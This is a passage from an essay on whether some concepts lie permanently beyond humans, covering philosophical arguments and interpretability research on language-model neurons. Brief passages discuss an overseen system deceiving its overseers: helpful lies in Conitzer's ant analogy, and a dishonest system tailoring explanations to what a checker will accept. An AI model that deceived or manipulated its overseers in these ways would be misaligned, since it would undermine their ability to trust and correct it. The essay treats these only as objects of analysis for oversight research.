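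A person who worked with the AI can explain some of what a proof leaves out. Tao notes that the Riemann proof at least has a human author to ask. OpenAI has listed itself as sole author on its results since May, so a reader who gets stuck on one has no named person to write to.

Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample contains a false start. He sets three goals, reaches two of them with the four-dimensional map, finds that the third fails, and cuts a slice to fix it. This shows the reader what the slice is for, much as Lakatos's pupils see why they need simple polyhedra. But Tao devised that route after seeing the answer, and he doesn't say in the post whether Fable tried anything like it.

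## People and ants: are some concepts beyond any human?

Nobody can give a direct example of an idea that no human could ever have. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy instead, with humans as the superintelligent machine and ants as the humans. The ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and the humans have to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts.

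Conitzer, a computer scientist, imagines seven short memoirs by these humans. In the first, they build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans do not know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second, killing an anteater beside a colony gives the humans deep satisfaction, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the nests. Some ants die as a result, but the ants could not understand what an anteater farm is even if someone tried to explain it.

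In the fourth memoir, the humans are an oracle, free to study whatever they like but able to help the ants only by informing them. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus wipes out colonies. In the fifth memoir, the humans can act on their theories as long as the ants would recognise each action. They can steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies still collapse.

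By the seventh memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature.

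An ant without the concept of infection can't ask about it and couldn't use a true answer, though it might still benefit from a false one. If humans could tell ants where predators are, they could falsely report a predator wherever there was an infected ant, and the healthy ants would stay away. But the ants couldn't tell a helpful lie from a harmful one.

Conitzer assumes, for the sake of the analogy, that a superintelligent machine would be as far above us as we are above ants. Conitzer considers the alternative that people could learn anything significant with enough time and help, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. The analogy leaves out the important fact that people, unlike ants, can learn from explanations.

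### The case for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for cognitive closure in 1989. He called a mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans were exempt from such limits.

His main example was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asked how we could discover it. Introspection gives us access to our experiences but not to the brain. Observing the brain shows us cells and currents, and he thought theories built to explain such observations would only ever need more concepts of the same sort. If so, we cannot discover the property either way, though another kind of mind might understand it easily.

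The claim about theories is the weak step. Physicists have explained observations with concepts very unlike anything they observed, such as the quantum property called spin. McGinn would have to show that the concept we need for consciousness is harder for us to form than spin was.

Noam Chomsky distinguished "problems", which people have some idea how to approach, from "mysteries", which remain as obscure as when they were first raised. He compared us to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct path turns right at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky thought that such limits come with abilities. Children learn a language from little evidence because they are born ready for languages of a certain kind, and the same inborn structure would make other conceivable languages very hard to learn. If people also have an inborn talent for forming scientific theories, it presumably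 favours some theories and excludes others.

This is a good general reason to expect limits on what people will discover unaided, but a weaker reason to expect limits on what they could learn from a teacher. Hardly anyone would work out quantum mechanics alone, yet thousands of students learn to use it every year.

In 1986, Thomas Nagel made a comparison with people who can talk and go to lessons. He observed that someone with a permanent mental age of nine can't learn to understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, both would still be true, but nobody could understand them. Nagel suggested that there could be beings who understand things we can't, just as we understand things those people can't. He was partly answering Davidson, whose argument against untranslatable languages would seem to let the people in that world wrongly conclude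 that there was nothing they couldn't understand.

Nagel's case is more convincing than the comparison with ants, but it doesn't show what stops such a person from learning. They might be unable to form a concept, or they might lose track of long arguments. Closure means failing however much time and help one gets, and nobody has been taught for long enough to establish that.

Daniel Dennett objected to these comparisons. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, he argued, because it can't even ask about them, whereas we can ask how the brain produces experience. This is somewhat encouraging, but people can ask a question long before they have the concepts for its answer. Greek geometers wanted to use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann showed that this is impossible by proving that π is not the root of any polynomial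 with whole-number coefficients. The Greeks could not have stated that result. In 1800 the question was more than two thousand years old and might have looked like one of Chomsky's mysteries, but people only lacked some of the algebra needed to answer it.

### The case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood, if they have enough time and help. He is the best-known defender of this view, called the universality thesis.

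Deutsch starts from Alan Turing's 1936 description of a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following the program's rules. Deutsch believes that a computer could simulate every physical process, including the thinking of any alien or machine. Another mind might be faster than ours or remember more, but we can build devices to make up for both. If we still could not explain something, he argues, no one could, and he regards belief in inexplicable things as belief in the supernatural.

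Deutsch makes a similar point using alphabets and numerals. People invented alphabets to write down the words they already used, then found that the same few letters could spell words nobody had yet thought of. Ten digits are likewise enough to write every whole number. He thinks human thought has gained a similarly unlimited reach, so people can state, criticise and improve explanations of anything.

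Bricman and colleagues discuss a fictional version of this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. The novel's "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a mind above a certain level of intelligence can reach any domain of thought. Nobody has proved anything like it about real minds. Bricman and colleagues ask, without answering, whether humans are already above that level. If we are, a machine that merely imitated human thinking could eventually reason about anything. If not, a machine might first have to become more intelligent than us, and it could then reach ideas that it had no way to teach us.

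Computers do have a threshold of this kind, and it is surprisingly low. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight entries. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given an endless row and the right starting pattern. If universal computation were enough for understanding, a row of coloured cells could understand anything. Deutsch could reply that the row could do so if it ran the right program, and that human minds already run such a program. But then understanding depends on the program, and Turing's result doesn't show whether ours is good enough.

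### Running a program by hand

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, has about eight billion adjustable numbers, so producing one word takes about 16 billion multiplications and additions. Someone who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would have the word after about 5,000 years, but no idea why the model produced it.

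John Searle made this point in 1980 with an imaginary room in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce fluent replies in Chinese. Some critics answered that the man, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still can't say what the conversation was about. Someone who ran an oracle's program by hand would be in the same position.

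Deutsch thinks that understanding is itself a program and that a brain could run it. He doesn't claim that simulating a mind is the same as understanding what it understands. The difficulty is getting the program into the brain. We can write any program into a computer's memory, but a brain changes mostly by learning, and learning may not be able to produce every program. One reason for doubt is Fodor's puzzle about how anyone learns a concept richer than the ones they already have.

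Universal computation weakens the comparison with animals, though. A person who knows what a prime number is can get through Chomsky's maze. People can also follow exact rules for symbols they don't yet understand, as Carey's pupils did with the formula for density, and sometimes the meaning comes later. Rats and ants can't do this, so their limits are poor evidence about human limits.

### Things nobody can picture

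Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can comprehend, because a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that people who cite this kind of evidence confuse two limits. People may be unable to picture a theory or find it natural, which Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure, and still be able to represent it.

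We can work out the parts of a four-dimensional cube even though nobody can picture one. It has 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes, which we can derive from an ordinary cube's parts just as we can derive those from a square's. We can also check these numbers with the four-dimensional version of Euler's formula, in which corners minus edges plus faces minus solids equals zero for any convex shape, and 16 − 32 + 24 − 8 = 0. Similarly, physicists can predict how qubits will behave, often without doing the full calculation, but they still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. They may disagree because they lack a concept, but we can't tell from the disagreement whether people could acquire it.

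In 2020 Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis added that arguments for closure usually consider a single brain working without aids. Scientists use instruments that turn ultraviolet light or faint radio waves into something they can see. They use notation to carry out steps they could not keep in their heads, and institutions let thousands of people divide up a problem and check one another's work. People can combine these aids in endless ways, so a limit on what one person can do with one tool may not apply to a group using many.

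This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know where the limit is. It doesn't show that there is no limit, because tools can also give people results they don't understand. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part has someone who can explain it to the people working on the next part. By contrast, mathematicians using Lean became certain of the Riemann hypothesis before any of them could explain the proof's central step.

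### What the impossibility theorems prove

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the limit is mathematical. The paper claims that, for certain decisions made by advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation. Its arguments draw on several well-established theorems, but each argument needs a further premise.

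The first argument treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the system that made the decision, with nothing relevant left out. No method can shorten every possible message. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two of the eight would have to share an abbreviation. Fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length can be shortened by ten digits or more. But most of these strings are random, whereas ordinary English text shrinks to well under half its length because it is full of patterns. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if an AI's decisions are more like random strings than like English.

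We would also have to assume that leaving anything out makes an explanation inaccurate, which is true only in some cases. Yampolskiy's example is a system that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and explains its decision by citing one or two. Suppose it approves anyone who scores above zero, and income and debts give this applicant five points. If the other 98 facts together could take away at most four, then income and debts fully explain the approval. If they could take away six, Yampolskiy is right that the short explanation is incomplete.

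Another argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It implies that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from those axioms. Yampolskiy compares an AI's decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But when a program gives a certain output for a certain input, the record of the run is always a proof that it does, though it may be unbearably long. If a statement has no proof from the axioms, a machine can't prove it from them either. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't identify anything that machines could understand and people couldn't.

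Yampolskiy also notes that simple kinds of computing machine can't do everything that more powerful kinds can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because it would eventually run out of memory for the count. This is a theorem too, but it separates people from AI only if they are machines of different kinds. Real brains and real computers both have finite memory, and with unlimited paper and time a person can compute whatever a computer can. Yampolskiy concedes this and makes a practical claim instead, that people can keep about seven things in mind while a machine might keep a trillion. That is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to understand a 549-move chess win, but the difficulty comes from the win's length rather than from concepts people can't grasp.

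The paper's other argument is that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high. IQ tests rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, about one person in 10²³ would score that high. An IQ score doesn't measure anything about a concept, and nobody has shown that any concept requires a minimum IQ that good teaching can't lower.

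In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge these gaps. They list the 2019 paper's two claims as not proven, because the claims rest on treating an explanation as a proof. They add that the paper defines understanding vaguely and doesn't say how to measure accuracy. They do count a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. It shows that no agent can comprehend itself, where comprehending a program means being able to produce correct proofs about it. The theorem doesn't rule out one agent explaining a particular answer to another.

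The survey's own contribution seems more worrying in practice. Any explanation shorter than the full record of a decision leaves out detail, so several different explanations will usually fit the same decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that someone checking the decision can't tell these explanations apart, and that a dishonest system gains more the better it can predict what the checker will accept. This problem can arise even when people have all the concepts involved, and it is close to the problem of the human simulator in the diamond vault.

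### Alien concepts

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have a practical interest in whether some concepts are beyond any human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the AlphaZero study's diagram, which shows human and machine concepts as overlapping circles. They mark off a region within the machine's circle for "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but can never be understood by people.

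Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state two versions of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they model on Deutsch's universality. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. In both, people have as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define "explanatory complexity class". They offer no argument that either version is true, but they do argue that if even the weak one is false, attempts to explain neural networks to people will hit obstacles that nobody can overcome.

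Their account of alien concepts contains an ambiguity. They describe these concepts as incomprehensible to humans and also as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. But historians learn "phlogiston" without an exact translation, so a machine concept that resists translation need not be alien. (A concept that meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent would be an unlikely candidate in any case.)

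The weak principle might also be true without helping someone who consults an oracle. People may understand most of what a machine does but be stuck on the one step that decides the answer, as readers of the Riemann proof are now.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general reason for hope, which also bears on Yampolskiy's argument about compression. A network that handles new cases well must have learned regularities in its training data, and anything with regularities has a shorter description. They add that a shorter description isn't always a clearer one, since compressing a file doesn't make it easier to understand.

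### Neurons that make sense after all

For years, the evidence from inside neural networks looked discouraging. Each neuron in a language model computes a number for every piece of text. Researchers had hoped to find out what each neuron stands for, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In an image model, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret single neurons and trained second networks to separate the concepts in the first.

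In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neural networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. When researchers first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret once the model is given later improvements in network design, with its size and training data unchanged. The essay concludes that the neurons had been hard to interpret mostly because of flaws in the old design, and that weak tools for studying them had made the problem look worse. For one open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

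Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates neurons and what effect the neurons have. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

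Some neurons still look mixed. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in a very small Gemma model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. These descriptions are of what activates the neurons, so they don't directly contradict Shone and Dunlap's results. The Gospel neuron would also have looked mixed by that method.

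These results weaken the suspicion that machines are full of alien concepts. The neurons that resisted description had been the most obvious place to look for such concepts, and many of them turned out to have ordinary functions. The failure to interpret them, like the failure to picture a four-dimensional cube, reflected the people and their methods more than any permanent limit.

But people can understand every part of something and still not follow the whole, as with the moves in a very long chess win. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that only a few neurons matter at any moment. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer made its predictions only 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models. As the Gemma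 3 models got larger, the share of neurons they needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many, or nearly 290,000 for each piece of a word. Nobody could read descriptions of that many neurons, even if each description was clear.

The results may also not extend to the most capable systems. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the unpublished designs that leading companies use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining whole networks to more immediate safety work. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning,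 so more of the reasoning people would need to understand now happens inside the network.

Readable neurons are already useful for some of this work, in cases where people have words for what they want to find. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

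These language models learned largely from human writing, and a system that made discoveries mainly through its own experiments might be different. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research focuses on concepts that people readily understand, and few researchers have looked for concepts that a model relies on but that don't fit human categories. A label that fits a neuron fairly well can also hide how the model's concept differs from the human one, as "sentiment neuron" may have done.

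Researchers could look for alien concepts more directly by starting with neurons that affect a model's answers but whose activity no description predicts. They could test whether people can learn from examples to predict when such a neuron will be active, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. If people succeeded, the concept would only have been unfamiliar, but failure could mean that it was alien, that the examples were badly chosen, or that the lessons were too short.
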